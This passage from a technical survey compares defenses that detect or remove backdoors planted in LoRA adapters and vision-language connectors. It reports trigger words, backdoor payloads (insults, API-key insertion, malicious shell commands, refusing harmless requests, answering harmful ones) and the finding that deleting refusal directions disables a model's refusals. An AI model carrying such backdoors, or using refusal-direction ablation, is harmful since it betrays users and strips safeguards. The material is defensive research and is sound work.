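A control experiment by Yang and colleagues supports the idea that the angles matter. For each attack on LLaVA's captions, they removed the same number of directions, chosen in three different ways. Removing the hijacked directions always reduced the ASR to zero, although they accounted for only 3% to 15% of the update's squared size. Removing random directions from the same subspace left average ASRs between 37% and 71%. Removing the directions best aligned with the reference took out more of the update, damaged the captions and still left four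 of the six backdoors at least partly working.

Yang and colleagues also measured how much of the update's squared size along the hijacked directions remained after each defense. The older methods left at least 93%, and OrthoPurify left at most 17%. This measure favors OrthoPurify because it counts what that method is designed to remove. It also doesn't always show whether an attack still works. Fine-Pruning, one of the older methods, brought the ASR below 1% for two of the six attacks on LLaVA's captions.

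### Why the hijacked directions are weak by themselves

When Yang and colleagues kept only the update's hijacked directions, the attack success rate was low. They conclude that the backdoor uses some of the task's directions and cannot produce the payload without them.

For example, suppose the language model writes the payload only when the connector's signal for it has a strength of at least 4, and a triggered image gets 3 from a hijacked direction and 2 from a task direction. The total of 5 exceeds the threshold, but neither direction reaches it alone, so removing either one stops the attack. A threshold would also explain why the two attacks in the control experiment failed when the best-aligned directions were removed. The hijacked directions are the better ones to remove because losing them harms task performance less, even though they do not contain the whole backdoor.

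### Does this carry over to LoRA?

Yang and colleagues report one LoRA test, on LLaVA-7B. The attack success rate fell from 100% to zero for one attack and to 1.6% for another, while the caption scores fell by less than one point. They do not say which layers the LoRA adapted, how they built the reference for comparison, or how well the model writes captions without the LoRA update. Without that last number, we cannot tell from the caption scores whether the edit was selective or removed most of the update.

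LoRA training normally starts with B at zero and A filled with random numbers, and the input directions of BA always lie in the span of A's rows. If the defender trains a new rank-8 adapter for a few steps as the reference, the rows of its A matrix will still be close to their random starting values. Two random eight-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space typically have principal angles above 80°. If the rows of the suspect adapter's A matrix are also close to their own random start, the 50° rule will mark all eight directions as hijacked and delete the entire update.

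If the reference started from the suspect's own A, the two input spaces would be nearly the same and the rule would remove nothing. Comparing output directions looks more promising, because B's columns come entirely from training. But removing output directions can damage a task that shares them with the payload, as it does in case B.

Measurements of trained adapters also suggest that a clean reference may have little in common with a benign adapter under test. *Mostly Reading* (2026) compared the updates of 150 adapters, each trained on different documents, and found an average cosine of 0.0066. Adapters trained on closely related documents were almost as dissimilar as the rest. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) found near-zero similarity between adapters trained separately on two sets of math word problems. Both results compare whole updates. Two updates can have a cosine of zero and still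 share a subspace, so these results do not rule out small principal angles. The similarity in *Mostly Reading* was also far above chance, so a method that can use a faint signal might still work.

Fu and Gao's measurements raise a different doubt. The average overlap they found between trigger-difference and clean directions corresponds to an angle of about 42°, below OrthoPurify's threshold. The angle was under 60° in 126 of the 165 matrices they could measure. They compared single output directions, while OrthoPurify compares whole input subspaces, and a trigger-difference direction is not purely a backdoor direction. Still, these angles look much smaller than the nearly perpendicular ones in the connectors.

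### Making new backdoors to find the old one

Li and Kim's BD-VAX, from March 2026, does not need a model known to be clean. The defender plants new backdoors in the suspect model and looks for the parts of the network that change, on the assumption that the original backdoor uses the same parts. For a suspect LoRA adapter, the procedure is:

1. Draw 500 ordinary instructions, and make poisoned copies with an invented trigger and behavior.
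2. Fine-tune one copy of the suspect model on the ordinary and poisoned examples together, and another on the ordinary examples only. Subtract the second set of weights from the first.
3. Repeat with other instructions, triggers and behaviors until there are six pairs.
4. Score each neuron in the MLP blocks by how much its weights differ within the pairs, plus a small bonus if the six differences point the same way.
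5. Delete the adapter's update for the highest-scoring neurons, 35% of them on a 7B model and 40% on a 13B model. Then fine-tune the adapter on about 200 clean examples.

Both models in a pair start from the suspect model and learn the same ordinary examples, so the subtraction largely cancels the original backdoor and the ordinary learning. The remaining difference shows how the suspect model learns a new backdoor. The deleted neurons are rows or columns of the weight matrices, so the edit does not depend on how the adapter's author split the update into rank channels.

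Li and Kim tested BD-VAX on adapters for Llama-2 chat models. One kind of backdoor, which they call sentiment steering, made the model insult the user, and the other made it refuse harmless requests. Each figure is the average ASR over five attacks.

| Model and backdoor | Unedited | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning | BD-VAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, insults | 28.2% | 10.6% | 6.1% | 0.9% |
| 7B, refusals | 82.0% | 52.3% | 65.4% | 10.8% |
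| 13B, insults | 52.4% | 25.5% | 17.6% | 3.5% |
| 13B, refusals | 84.8% | 69.9% | 82.8% | 12.9% |

The version of Fine-Pruning used in the adapter tests chose neurons at random, so it also serves as a control. The gap between the last two columns suggests that the scores find neurons that matter, especially for the refusal backdoors.

The size of the change seems to account for most of the reduction in attack success rate (ASR). When Li and Kim scored neurons by size alone, one refusal backdoor ended with an ASR of 10.3%, compared with 10.7% for the combined score and 77.0% for agreement between the pairs alone. The agreement bonus did preserve slightly more general ability.

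BD-VAX also depends on guessing the right kind of behavior. Li and Kim took the neurons they had found with insult backdoors and used them against a refusal backdoor in a model whose full weights they could edit. The attack success rate was still 84.3%, compared with 7.5% when the invented backdoors matched the real one's behavior. Neurons found with one insult trigger worked against other insult triggers. The defender therefore doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need invented backdoors that cause behavior similar to the real one's.

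Mistral-7B needed a different edit. Deleting the updates for 40% of MLP neurons and two attention heads left an attack success rate of 53.3%, and lowering it to 8.1% required deleting the updates for eight heads. A defender without the trigger could not directly tell that two heads were too few.

BD-VAX requires 12 fine-tuning runs before the final repair. Li and Kim give no running time, but Fu and Gao needed almost nine minutes to train one clean adapter on 1,000 examples for a model with only half a billion parameters. BD-VAX is therefore better suited to a hub that checks an adapter once than to a user who is about to load it.

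### Comparing the suspect with a library of backdoors

A defender could do most of this training in advance. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Form*, describe ProtoPurify, a method for a service that cleans many models built on the same base. The service trains pairs of LoRA models on public datasets, one poisoned and one clean, and subtracts the clean weights from the poisoned ones. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) defines a backdoor vector by the same subtraction. ProtoPurify averages 50 such vectors for each dataset into a "prototype", then cleans a suspect model as follows:

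1. Choose the prototype with the highest cosine similarity to the suspect's update.
2. Compare the two layer by layer. The similarity usually jumps at some depth, and the method leaves the layers below that point alone.
3. In each remaining matrix, compute the SVD of ΔW and score each singular direction by |uᵢᵀPvᵢ|, where P is the matching part of the prototype.
4. Multiply the strength of unusually high-scoring directions by 1 − α, with α between 0.9 and 1.

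A direction scores highly only if the prototype links a similar input to a similar output. Each direction is ranked only against others in the same matrix, so the ranking could work even if all the overlaps are small, as long as the backdoor overlaps with the prototype more than the skill does.

But ProtoPurify can weaken only whole singular directions, which is a disadvantage in case B. Even if the prototype matched the backdoor perfectly, with P = b f₂ᵀ, the two singular directions would score 0.85 and 0.10. Deleting the first would be the same as truncating the strongest direction, which also removes most of the task output. OrthoPurify avoids this because it can combine singular directions before removing anything.

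Chen and colleagues tested four attacks on five text-classification datasets, excluding prototypes built from the dataset being tested. On Llama-3-8B, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 97.2% to 10.1% and average accuracy from 82.4% to 80.9%. On Mistral-7B, the average ASR fell from 93.8% to 14.3% and average accuracy from 82.7% to 80.2%. The highest remaining ASR was 33.1%. Prototypes from classification also worked on chat models, where they reduced the ASRs of three attacks to between 6% and 9%.

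The method needs the clean half of each pair. When Chen and colleagues used the poisoned updates without subtracting the clean ones, one attack on a movie-review classifier still had an ASR of 52.1%, compared with 4.4% for the full method. On an emotion dataset, skipping the subtraction reduced accuracy to 6%, because the prototype then contained the task as well as the backdoor.

The library also has to contain the right attacks. Prototypes made from ten vectors of the relevant trigger types left ASRs between 5.3% and 11.6%, while prototypes made from ten random vectors left ASRs between 23.8% and 37.2%. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) similarly found that vectors from one image dataset could remove backdoors from image models trained on other datasets when the attack was the same.

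ProtoPurify takes 5 to 10 minutes per model once a library has been built. Building a library from 50 pairs for each of five datasets would take up to 500 training runs, and a different base model would need its own library.

### When the reference lacks a legitimate skill

A reference shows only what training on its examples would change, so anything else in the suspect can look foreign. In the two-dimensional example, suppose f₂ is a rare kind of legitimate question, such as one about drug interactions, instead of a trigger, and b is the correct answer. If the clean examples include no such question, the calculation stays the same, so OrthoPurify still finds f₂ at 90° and removes the ability to answer it.

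Small samples make such omissions likely. If 2% of prompts need a skill, a random set of 64 examples will miss it 27% of the time, and a set of eight will miss it 85% of the time. Yang and colleagues found that eight examples were enough to bring the ASR to zero, but removing a backdoor is easier than preserving the adapter's useful skills. Even if the sample contains the skill, its direction may be too weak to appear among the reference's ten strongest.

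Yang and colleagues tested unrepresentative references by changing the clean data. All of them still reduced the ASR to zero, but most cost more skill:

| Clean data for the reference | Caption score, noise-patch backdoor | Caption score, inserted-phrase backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 121.5 | 107.7 |
| Same dataset | 125.9 | 130.1 |
| Different images | 111.8 | 122.4 |
| Shorter captions | 112.0 | 121.2 |
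| Questions instead of captions | 119.3 | 108.6 |

OrthoPurify also marked directions as hijacked in all four models tested without backdoors. Removing those directions improved three of the scores but lowered LLaVA's question-answering score from 71.0 to 66.9. A large angle alone is therefore not evidence of a backdoor.

These tests measure average performance on one task, which can hide the loss of a rare skill. If 2% of prompts need the skill, losing it completely lowers average accuracy by at most two percentage points. The evaluation of BD-VAX has a similar gap, because the repair used general instructions and the benchmarks did not test a specialty missing from them. On one 7B adapter, the average over eight general benchmarks rose from 62.8 to 66.5 after the repair, close to a clean model's 66.3.

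A defender can reduce the risk by adding examples of every advertised skill and testing each skill separately after the edit. The examples should not come from the adapter's author, who could include the trigger and make the backdoor look ordinary. A fully trained clean adapter would be a more complete reference, and Fu and Gao use one to fill the channels that their edit empties. However, a user who already has a clean adapter for the same task has little reason to repair a suspect one.

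## Does removing a backdoor weaken the refusal of harmful requests?

Removing a backdoor can weaken refusal. When Kim and colleagues removed one from a Gemma model by deleting a single direction from its weights, the share of harmful requests that drew harmful answers rose by 14 percentage points. Protecting four refusal-related directions cut the increase to about 6 points. LoRA-Patch instead pushes the model toward refusing, which partly suppresses backdoors that unlock harmful answers but has no obvious use against other kinds.

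### How to find a refusal direction

Both methods work with the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. Researchers usually find a refusal direction by running harmful and harmless prompts through the model, averaging the residual stream over each group and subtracting one average from the other. This gives a candidate for each layer. As *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) explains, they then remove each candidate from the activations and keep the one whose removal most reduces the probability that the model opens with words such as "Sorry".

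*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that removing a single direction from the activations at every layer largely stops chat models from refusing harmful requests. Adding that direction makes them refuse harmless ones.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) later compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those made for safety reasons and those made because the model lacks an ability, and found a different refusal direction for each.

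Kim and colleagues looked for four refusal directions by comparing harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered. Because all the requests were harmful, the difference reflects refusal and not the topic. The average difference over 100 pairs gave the main direction, and an SVD of the remaining variation between pairs gave three more. To test the directions, they removed them at one middle layer while the model responded to 128 harmful requests that it had previously refused. As controls, they removed random components of equal size.

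| Removed | Gemma: refusals | Random controls | Qwen: refusals | Random controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.3% | – | 96.1% | – |
| Main direction | 48.4% | 73–92% | 69.5% | 83–87% |
| Three additional directions | 26.6% | 64–74% | 59.4% | 74–84% |
| All four | 18.0% | 56–81% | 43.8% | 73–81% |

The three additional directions mattered more than the main one. The controls also reduced refusals, so almost any large disturbance seems to make a model somewhat less likely to refuse.

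### Backdoor directions overlap with refusal directions

Kim and colleagues estimate a backdoor direction b in a similar way, by comparing average activations on responses to the same 100 prompts with and without the trigger. They then measure b's overlap with the refusal subspace, on a scale from 0 (none of b lies in it) to 1 (all of b does). In a model of this size, a random direction would have an overlap of about 0.04 with four directions.

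| Backdoor behavior | Gemma: main direction | Gemma: all four | Qwen: main direction | Qwen: all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults the user | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Inserts an API key into code | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Refuses harmless requests | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

Squaring an overlap gives the share of b's squared length inside the subspace. For the insult backdoor on Gemma, the main direction accounts for about 1% and all four directions together for 16%, so a defender who protected only the main direction would miss most of the overlap. For the refusal backdoors, however, the main direction accounts for more than half of the overlap. It is less clear why insults overlap with refusal at all, but it may be because both replace the answer the user asked for.

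### How NEEDLE edits the weights

NEEDLE, which Kim and colleagues proposed in October 2026, removes b while protecting the refusal subspace. It requires no training, but the defender must already know the trigger to estimate b. It edits the model's own weights, with any adapter merged into them. In each layer from the 12th to the 34th, it changes the two matrices that write to the residual stream, one in the attention block and one in the MLP block.

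Let the four columns of R be the refusal directions, and let u be the part of b outside their subspace:

u = (I − RRᵀ)b.

The edit replaces each matrix W with

W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖².

The new matrix writes nothing along b, because bᵀu = ‖u‖². Since u is perpendicular to every refusal direction, RᵀW′ = RᵀW, so the matrix's output along those directions is unchanged.

Case B from the earlier sections shows the drawback of meeting both conditions. Its update is 2·e₁f₁ᵀ + 3·b f₂ᵀ, with b = (e₁ + e₂)/√2. If e₁ is the only protected direction, then u = e₂/√2 and ‖u‖² = ½, so the edit multiplies the output's component along b by √2·e₂ and subtracts the result from the output.

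| Edit | Output for an ordinary prompt | Output for the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2e₁ | 3b |
| Project out b | e₁ − e₂ | 0 |
| NEEDLE, protecting e₁ | 2(e₁ − e₂) | 3(e₁ − e₂)/√2 |

With NEEDLE, the triggered output has no component along b, but its size is still 3. The ordinary output keeps its full 2e₁ and gains an unwanted −2e₂, twice as much as under plain projection.

More generally, if b has overlap c with the protected subspace, an output along b is multiplied by c/√(1 − c²). This factor is 1 in case B, where c is 0.71, and would be 0.44 for the insult backdoor on Gemma and 0.73 on Qwen. The defense therefore depends on later layers not turning what remains of the output into the payload.

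Protecting each matrix separately is not quite enough, because edits to early layers change the inputs to later ones. NEEDLE therefore works through the layers in order and corrects each one after editing it:

1. Run the partly edited model on stored prompts and responses, both harmful and harmless.
2. At four positions in each, measure how far the activations have drifted from the original model's along the four refusal directions.
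3. Fit a linear map from the MLP block's internal activations to the four missing amounts. Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, keeps the map from becoming extreme.
4. Add the map to the MLP output matrix, using output directions that restore the refusal components without writing anything along b.

The edit adds a matrix of rank 1, and the correction adds one of rank at most 4. A user could therefore store the result as a larger adapter, of rank 13 instead of 8 for the adapters in these tests, without changing the base model's files.

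### What NEEDLE costs

Kim and colleagues tested three backdoor behaviors with two triggers each, the word "BadMagic" and a statement of the current year. They used rank-8 LoRA training to implant the backdoors in four-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen models. Before the edit, every ASR was at least 97.5%. The last two columns give the share of 749 harmful requests that received harmful answers before and after the edit.

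| Model and backdoor | ASR after: word | ASR after: year | Harmful answers: word | Harmful answers: year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, insults | 3.0% | 0.5% | 47.5% → 53.4% | 64.3% → 67.3% |
| Gemma, refusals | 0% | 6.5% | 6.8% → 15.9% | 4.4% → 8.7% |
| Gemma, API key | 0% | 0% | 23.1% → 24.0% | 23.4% → 23.9% |
| Qwen, insults | 2.0% | 1.0% | 37.4% → 41.4% | 57.0% → 28.5% |
| Qwen, refusals | 11.5% | 15.5% | 4.4% → 6.9% | 1.2% → 2.9% |
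| Qwen, API key | 0% | 0% | 24.8% → 24.7% | 24.8% → 22.8% |

The average attack success rate fell to 1.7% on Gemma and 5.0% on Qwen. Scores on five general benchmarks fell by less than 1% on average relative to the unedited model. Kim and colleagues also used KL divergence, which is zero when two models predict identically, to measure how much next-token probabilities changed on ordinary prompts. NEEDLE's averages were 0.03 and 0.11, compared with 0.38 to 0.73 for four defenses that retrain the model.

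The rate of harmful answers rose by an average of 3.9 points on Gemma and fell by an average of 3.7 points on Qwen. The Qwen average is misleading because it depends on one model, where the rate fell by 28.5 points. Across the other five Qwen models, the rate rose by an average of 1.2 points.

The starting rates matter more than these changes. Before any edit, several models gave harmful answers to between a quarter and two-thirds of harmful requests, and NEEDLE is designed to preserve the model's existing refusals. A user whose adapter has already weakened those refusals would still need a separate repair, such as Safe LoRA.

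Refusal backdoors were the hardest to remove because their payload, refusal, is the behavior that NEEDLE protects. Kim and colleagues therefore estimated b differently for these backdoors. They had the backdoored model answer each prompt once without the trigger, then measured activations over that same answer with and without the trigger in the prompt, so that the comparison would not simply measure refusal.

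Retraining can weaken refusals too. Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples with the trigger inserted reduced the ASR of all four refusal backdoors to 0.5%, but the rate of harmful answers rose by 12 to 19 points. After the same training, the API-key backdoors still had ASRs of at least 84%.

### Which part of the method protects refusals?

Kim and colleagues removed parts of NEEDLE one at a time on the Gemma model with the "BadMagic" insult backdoor.

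| Version | ASR | Increase in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Remove b, protect nothing | 5.5% | 14.0 points |
| Protect the main refusal direction | 2.0% | 11.6 points |
| Protect all four, no correction | 2.0% | 6.7 points |
| Full method | 3.0% | 5.8 points |

Most of the benefit came from protecting the three additional directions. The correction step contributed less than one percentage point, or about seven of the 749 requests, so this test is weak evidence that the step helps. On Qwen, removing b without protection raised the rate of harmful answers by 12.8 points, while the full method raised it by 4.0 points.

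A defense that edits only the adapter may weaken refusals less. NEEDLE removes b from a matrix's entire output, including the part that comes from the trusted base model. Projecting b out of the adapter's B matrices leaves the base model's own refusal output in place. It could still remove adapter output that helped the adapted model refuse, and it might miss a backdoor in which the adapter makes the base weights produce output along b. Fu and Gao tested their projection on technical instructions, multiple-choice questions and formatting, none of which would reveal a loss of refusals.

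### LoRA-Patch steers the model instead of editing it

LoRA-Patch (Huo et al., November 2026) leaves both the adapter and the base model unchanged. It loads a small set of steering vectors alongside the adapter and adds them to the residual stream as the model runs. The defender needs the trusted base model and some harmful and harmless prompts, but doesn't need to know the trigger.

At each of the last eight layers, the method computes one refusal direction for the base model and another for the model with the adapter attached. Scale both to length one and call them r₀ and r₁. The part of r₁ perpendicular to r₀, also scaled to length one, is o. The patched activation is

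h′ = h + 1.1r₀ + 0.6o.

Huo and colleagues describe this as realigning the adapter's refusal directions with the base model's, but the formula moves every prompt toward refusal by adding the same vector to every activation at a given layer, whether or not the prompt is harmful. At the first patched layer, the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts therefore shift by the same amount, so the difference between them, which defines the refusal direction, stays the same.

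The five attacks were all jailbreak backdoors, which make the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger appears. The triggers were a word, a topic phrase, a statement of the year, all three together, and any one of the three. Huo and colleagues trained the adapters on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, with 5% of the examples poisoned. They repeated the test with a common-sense quiz. The table shows averages over the five attacks.

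| Model | ASR, math | Accuracy, math | ASR, common sense | Accuracy, common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.8% → 39.0% | 72.3% → 70.3% | 73.5% → 42.0% | 82.4% → 82.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% → 40.2% | 70.6% → 69.2% | 75.4% → 60.4% | 79.7% → 80.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.2% → 50.1% | 59.7% → 57.4% | 78.6% → 71.1% | 80.2% → 79.9% |

On the math adapters, fine-tuning, pruning and a third defense called CROW left average attack success rates between 72% and 80%. LoRA-Patch did much better, but the backdoor still worked on 39% to 50% of harmful prompts, so it was far from removed. On Mistral's common-sense adapters, the patch barely helped.

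The patch does not depend on how the adapter stores its update. On Llama-3-8B, it reduced the average attack success rate of DoRA adapters, which have a separately trained magnitude, from 82.8% to 35.6%.

### Does the patch make the model refuse too much?

Huo and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The accuracy figures show that a patched model still answers math problems and quiz questions, and patching changed math accuracy by less than two percentage points on adapters without a backdoor. But these questions don't resemble harmful requests, and over-refusal is more likely on prompts that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process.

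Adding a refusal direction may make the model refuse harmless requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* caused such refusals this way, although the strength and layers differ here. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* found that steering along any of its refusal directions reduced harmful answers but increased over-refusal.

The patch's settings also involve a tradeoff between ASR and math accuracy. Against the word trigger on Llama-3-8B, the strongest setting left an ASR of 10.1% instead of 22.2%, but math accuracy was 66.3% instead of 72.3%. Steering layers 8 to 15 instead of the last eight reduced both to zero, so the model may have been refusing everything or producing nonsense.

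Kim and colleagues ran a small check of this kind on NEEDLE. They searched the answers that models with refusal backdoors gave to 200 ordinary prompts for phrases such as "sorry" and "as an AI". After the edit, at most 1.5% of answers contained one. This check, too, did not include prompts that sound dangerous.

### Backdoors that have nothing to do with refusal

Pushing a model toward refusal makes sense when the backdoor is meant to stop it refusing, but many payloads work differently. In Fu and Gao's main adapter, the trigger adds a malicious shell command to the answer to a harmless question. A stronger tendency to refuse would help there only if the model refused the question or recognized the command as dangerous while writing it. The patch could make matters worse if the backdoor causes the model to refuse harmless requests.

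The shift in refusal direction that motivates LoRA-Patch may also be specific to jailbreaks. Huo and colleagues found that the refusal directions of five poisoned adapters had moved further from the base model's than a clean adapter's had. But the poisoned adapters had learned to answer harmful requests, which could shift the refusal direction even without a trigger. An adapter that learned to insert a shell command might show no shift. Testing LoRA-Patch on the insult and API-key backdoors that Kim and colleagues used would help answer both questions.

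### Fu and Gao tested variants of both methods

The results that Fu and Gao report under the names NEEDLE and LoRA-Patch come from adaptations that differ from the originals in important ways.

Their version of NEEDLE protects the adapter's main clean direction instead of refusal directions, edits only B, and has no correction step. It also uses a different formula, replacing B with (I − nnᵀ)B, where n is u scaled to length one. This removes only the part of the backdoor direction that lies outside the protected direction.

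In case B, protecting e₁ makes n equal to e₂. The variant leaves the ordinary output at 2e₁, but the triggered output becomes 2.12e₁, which still has a component of 1.5 along b. Half of the payload remains, whereas the original formula would leave none of it along b.

Fu and Gao say the variant failed to stop their backdoor because the task and backdoor directions in an adapter overlap heavily. This explanation fits the variant's formula. The original version would also remove the shared part, but it would disturb the adapter's other outputs more. Fu and Gao did not test whether removing the shared part would stop their backdoor.

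Their version of LoRA-Patch has even less in common with the original. It replaces B with

(I − vvᵀ)B + λwwᵀB,

where v is the trigger-difference direction, w is the main clean direction and λ sets how much to strengthen it. It edits the weights, uses no refusal directions and adds nothing to the activations at run time. Its ASR of zero is not evidence that the original patch would stop a shell-command backdoor, because projecting out v had already achieved zero without the second term. Fu and Gao's finding that both backdoors return after brief further training likewise applies to the variants.

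## What does sanitizing cost, and should every adapter be sanitized?

Besides weakening refusals, an edit can damage the skill the user downloaded the adapter for. In one test on a clean adapter, projecting out a single direction per matrix undid about three-quarters of what the adapter had taught the model. If most adapters are clean, screening them first and editing only the suspicious ones avoids most of this damage. But screens that work almost perfectly on familiar attacks can do much worse on new ones.

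### The cost depends on overlap

As case B showed, an output-side edit harms the task when the task and the payload overlap. Their directions in that case are 45 degrees apart, and projecting out b halves the task output along e₁, from 2 to 1. If the angle between them is θ, the projection multiplies the task output along its own direction by 1 − cos²θ, so it leaves that output unchanged at 90 degrees and removes it entirely at 0 degrees.

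Fu and Gao measure overlap as cos²θ, where θ is the angle between a matrix's trigger-difference direction and its main clean direction. Across 165 matrices in their main poisoned adapter, the overlap had a mean of 0.547 and a median of 0.605. In the adapter that begins its answers with a fixed heading, the mean was 0.469 and the median 0.510.

If the main clean direction carried the whole skill, an index of 0.547 would mean that the projection removes slightly more than half of it. The actual loss can be smaller, because a skill may use several directions in each matrix and a model can still output the right word when its signal is weaker. The index also counts every matrix equally, although some affect the answer much more than others. A high value is therefore a reason to test the edited adapter carefully, but it does not predict how much skill will be lost.

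### Testing what the adapter still does

To measure the cost of an edit, a user needs scores for the base model, the unedited adapter and the edited adapter. The share of the adapter's effect that survives is then

(edited − base) / (unedited − base).

This ratio is meaningful only if the adapter clearly improves the measure before sanitizing. The table gives the ratio for Fu and Gao's tests of trigger-difference projection on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

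| Adapter and measure | Base model | Unedited | Edited | Effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned adapter, 300 general questions | 38.7% | 41.3% | 38.3% | – |
| Standard poisoned adapter, three-part answers | 83.3% | 50.0% | 91.7% | – |
| Poisoned adapter with a fixed heading | 0% | 100% | 86% | 86% |
| Clean adapter, average reply length in characters | 140.8 | 56.0 | 119.2 | 25% |

The 300 multiple-choice questions cover arithmetic, logic and code, with 100 on each. The edited model answered 115 correctly and the base model 116, so Fu and Gao report no detectable loss of general reasoning. The unedited adapter answered 124 correctly, but its lead over the base model was small enough to be due to chance.

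On the three-part test, which checks whether answers follow a set structure, the poisoned adapter made the model worse than the base model, and the edit repaired the damage. Fu and Gao describe a test with 50 prompts, but the percentages match 10 successes out of 12 for the base model, 6 for the poisoned model and 11 for the edited model. If the test had only 12 prompts, the edited model beat the base model by one answer.

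The heading test is harder because the skill and the backdoor both affect how the answer begins. Fu and Gao trained the adapter to begin ordinary answers with "[Technical Solution]" and triggered ones with "[Malicious Shell]". The projection stopped the attack, but seven of the 50 test answers lost the correct heading. Deleting the four least active channels instead caused three to lose it. With so few prompts, the difference could be due to chance.

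The clean adapter had learned to give short replies containing commands. Trigger-free projection, which also removes useful directions, shrank its B matrix by 23%. The average reply more than doubled in length, moving three-quarters of the way back to the base model's average. The longer replies may still have contained the right commands, so this test shows a loss of style more clearly than a loss of knowledge. The test also covered only one adapter.

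### Why benchmarks and perplexity can miss the damage

A general benchmark mostly tests what the base model could already do. Removing an adapter's special skill moves the model back toward the base model, which may score just as well. On the 300 questions, deleting the adapter would have given 38.7%, slightly more than the edited adapter scored. A stable score can therefore show that an edit has not broken the model, but not that the adapter still has its special skill.

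Perplexity has a different problem, because it depends on which reference answers the tester chooses. Fu and Gao tested the clean adapter against generic, wordy references. Perplexity on these was 75.5 for the unedited adapter, 43.7 for the base model and 40.7 for the edited adapter. The edit lowered perplexity because the adapter lost its concise style and became more like the references. A lower score would normally indicate an improvement.

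On the heading adapter, by contrast, the projection raised perplexity from 8.2 to 12.9, compared with 24.6 for the base model, and edits that preserved more headings had lower perplexity. Perplexity can be useful when the references demonstrate the advertised skill, but a user who has such references can also test the skill directly.

### What compression shows about deleting directions

Researchers who compress finished adapters have also studied how much skill an adapter keeps when its rank is reduced. *LoRA on a Budget* (2026) describes a common rule that keeps the fewest top singular directions whose squared singular values add up to a chosen share of the total. If an update has singular values 3, 2 and 1, the squares are 9, 4 and 1. The top two account for 13/14, or 93%, so with a target of 90% the rule keeps two directions and deletes the third.

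*LoRAForge* (2026) measured how much of its rank each matrix needs to keep 90% of its squared size, using 20,332 adapted matrices from 85 task adapters. The median matrix needed 28.1% on a Llama model and 21.9% on a Qwen model, which would be about nine and seven directions, respectively, for a rank-32 adapter. *LoRAForge* cautions that keeping most of an update's size does not guarantee that the adapter still performs its task well.

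As an adapter is compressed to lower ranks, accuracy can fall slowly at first and then quickly. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) added together seven adapters for the same task, each trained for a different base model, and compressed the sum. Average accuracy over eight tasks was 90.0% at rank 64, 88.3% at rank 8, 82.7% at rank 4 and 67.6% at rank 1. A single adapter might tolerate compression better, since it contains only one of the seven updates. *Train Large, Deploy Compact* (2025) found that training at rank 64 and pruning to rank 8 gave better results than training at rank 8.

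These results are less encouraging for defenses that remove the strongest direction, which compression is designed to keep. If nine of 32 directions account for 90% of an update's squared size, the strongest must account for at least 10%, more than three times what it would if all 32 were equal.

### Screening adapters by their weights

A user can avoid damaging clean adapters by looking for signs of poisoning first. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, proposed a detector in February that reads only the adapter's weights:

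1. Add together the updates to the four attention matrices in layer 21, and compute the SVD of the sum.
2. Calculate five statistics: the largest singular value, its share of the total, the entropy of the singular values, the update's overall size, and its kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are unusually large.
3. Compare each statistic with its average over 400 clean adapters, measuring the difference in standard deviations.
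4. Combine the five differences into one score, using weights learned from labeled examples, and flag the adapter if the score exceeds a threshold.

On adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, the detector cleared 49 of 50 clean adapters and flagged 48 of 50 poisoned ones. A later version calculates the five statistics separately for each attention matrix, giving 20 measures. It made no errors on 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters for each of three model families. Zero false alarms among 50 clean adapters is still compatible with a true rate of almost 6%.

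The detector needs labeled clean and poisoned adapters for every new model family. Its performance also depends on where the adapter changes the model. A combined measure of the separation between clean and poisoned adapters was 0.79 at layer 21 but 0.07 at layer 9, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The larger concern is whether a detector works on adapters unlike those used to build it. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) tested the five-statistic version on Llama-2-7B adapters for classifying news articles, using four kinds of attack. Its AUC ranged from 0.37 to 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5. It did poorly even when the training and test adapters contained the same kind of attack.

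Their own detector, Z-PEFT, computes similar statistics for each attention head across many layers. Its AUC was at least 0.998 on attacks it had been trained on. Across the 12 pairings in which it was trained on one attack and tested on another, its AUC averaged 0.87 and fell as low as 0.60.

Lelle got similar results with another weight-based measure, the variation in update size across an adapter's matrices. It separated clean and poisoned adapters perfectly on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but its AUC was only 0.65 on the 7-billion-parameter version. A threshold set for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A defender can correct for rank, which the configuration file states, but correcting for the base model requires new reference adapters.

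Lelle's results transferred better between models when the test involved running the model. This behavioral test puts many candidate phrases before ordinary prompts and checks which ones change the answers. Thresholds set on the smaller Qwen model also worked on the larger one and on a Llama model. When none of the phrases resembled the trigger, the test still detected 83% to 87% of poisoned adapters with no false alarms, although the comparison included only four clean adapters. For a longer trigger made of common words, one of the test's two measures failed completely.

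### Rejecting suspicious prompts

A user can load the adapter unchanged and check each prompt instead of judging the whole adapter in advance. Obidov and Guo (2026) do this in *LoRAScan* by monitoring the r numbers that A produces at each adapted matrix. They found that a trigger tends to cause a large spike in these numbers at a few tokens.

For each matrix, let M be the largest magnitude at any token in the prompt and m the average magnitude. The spike score is

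s = M · log(1 + M/m).

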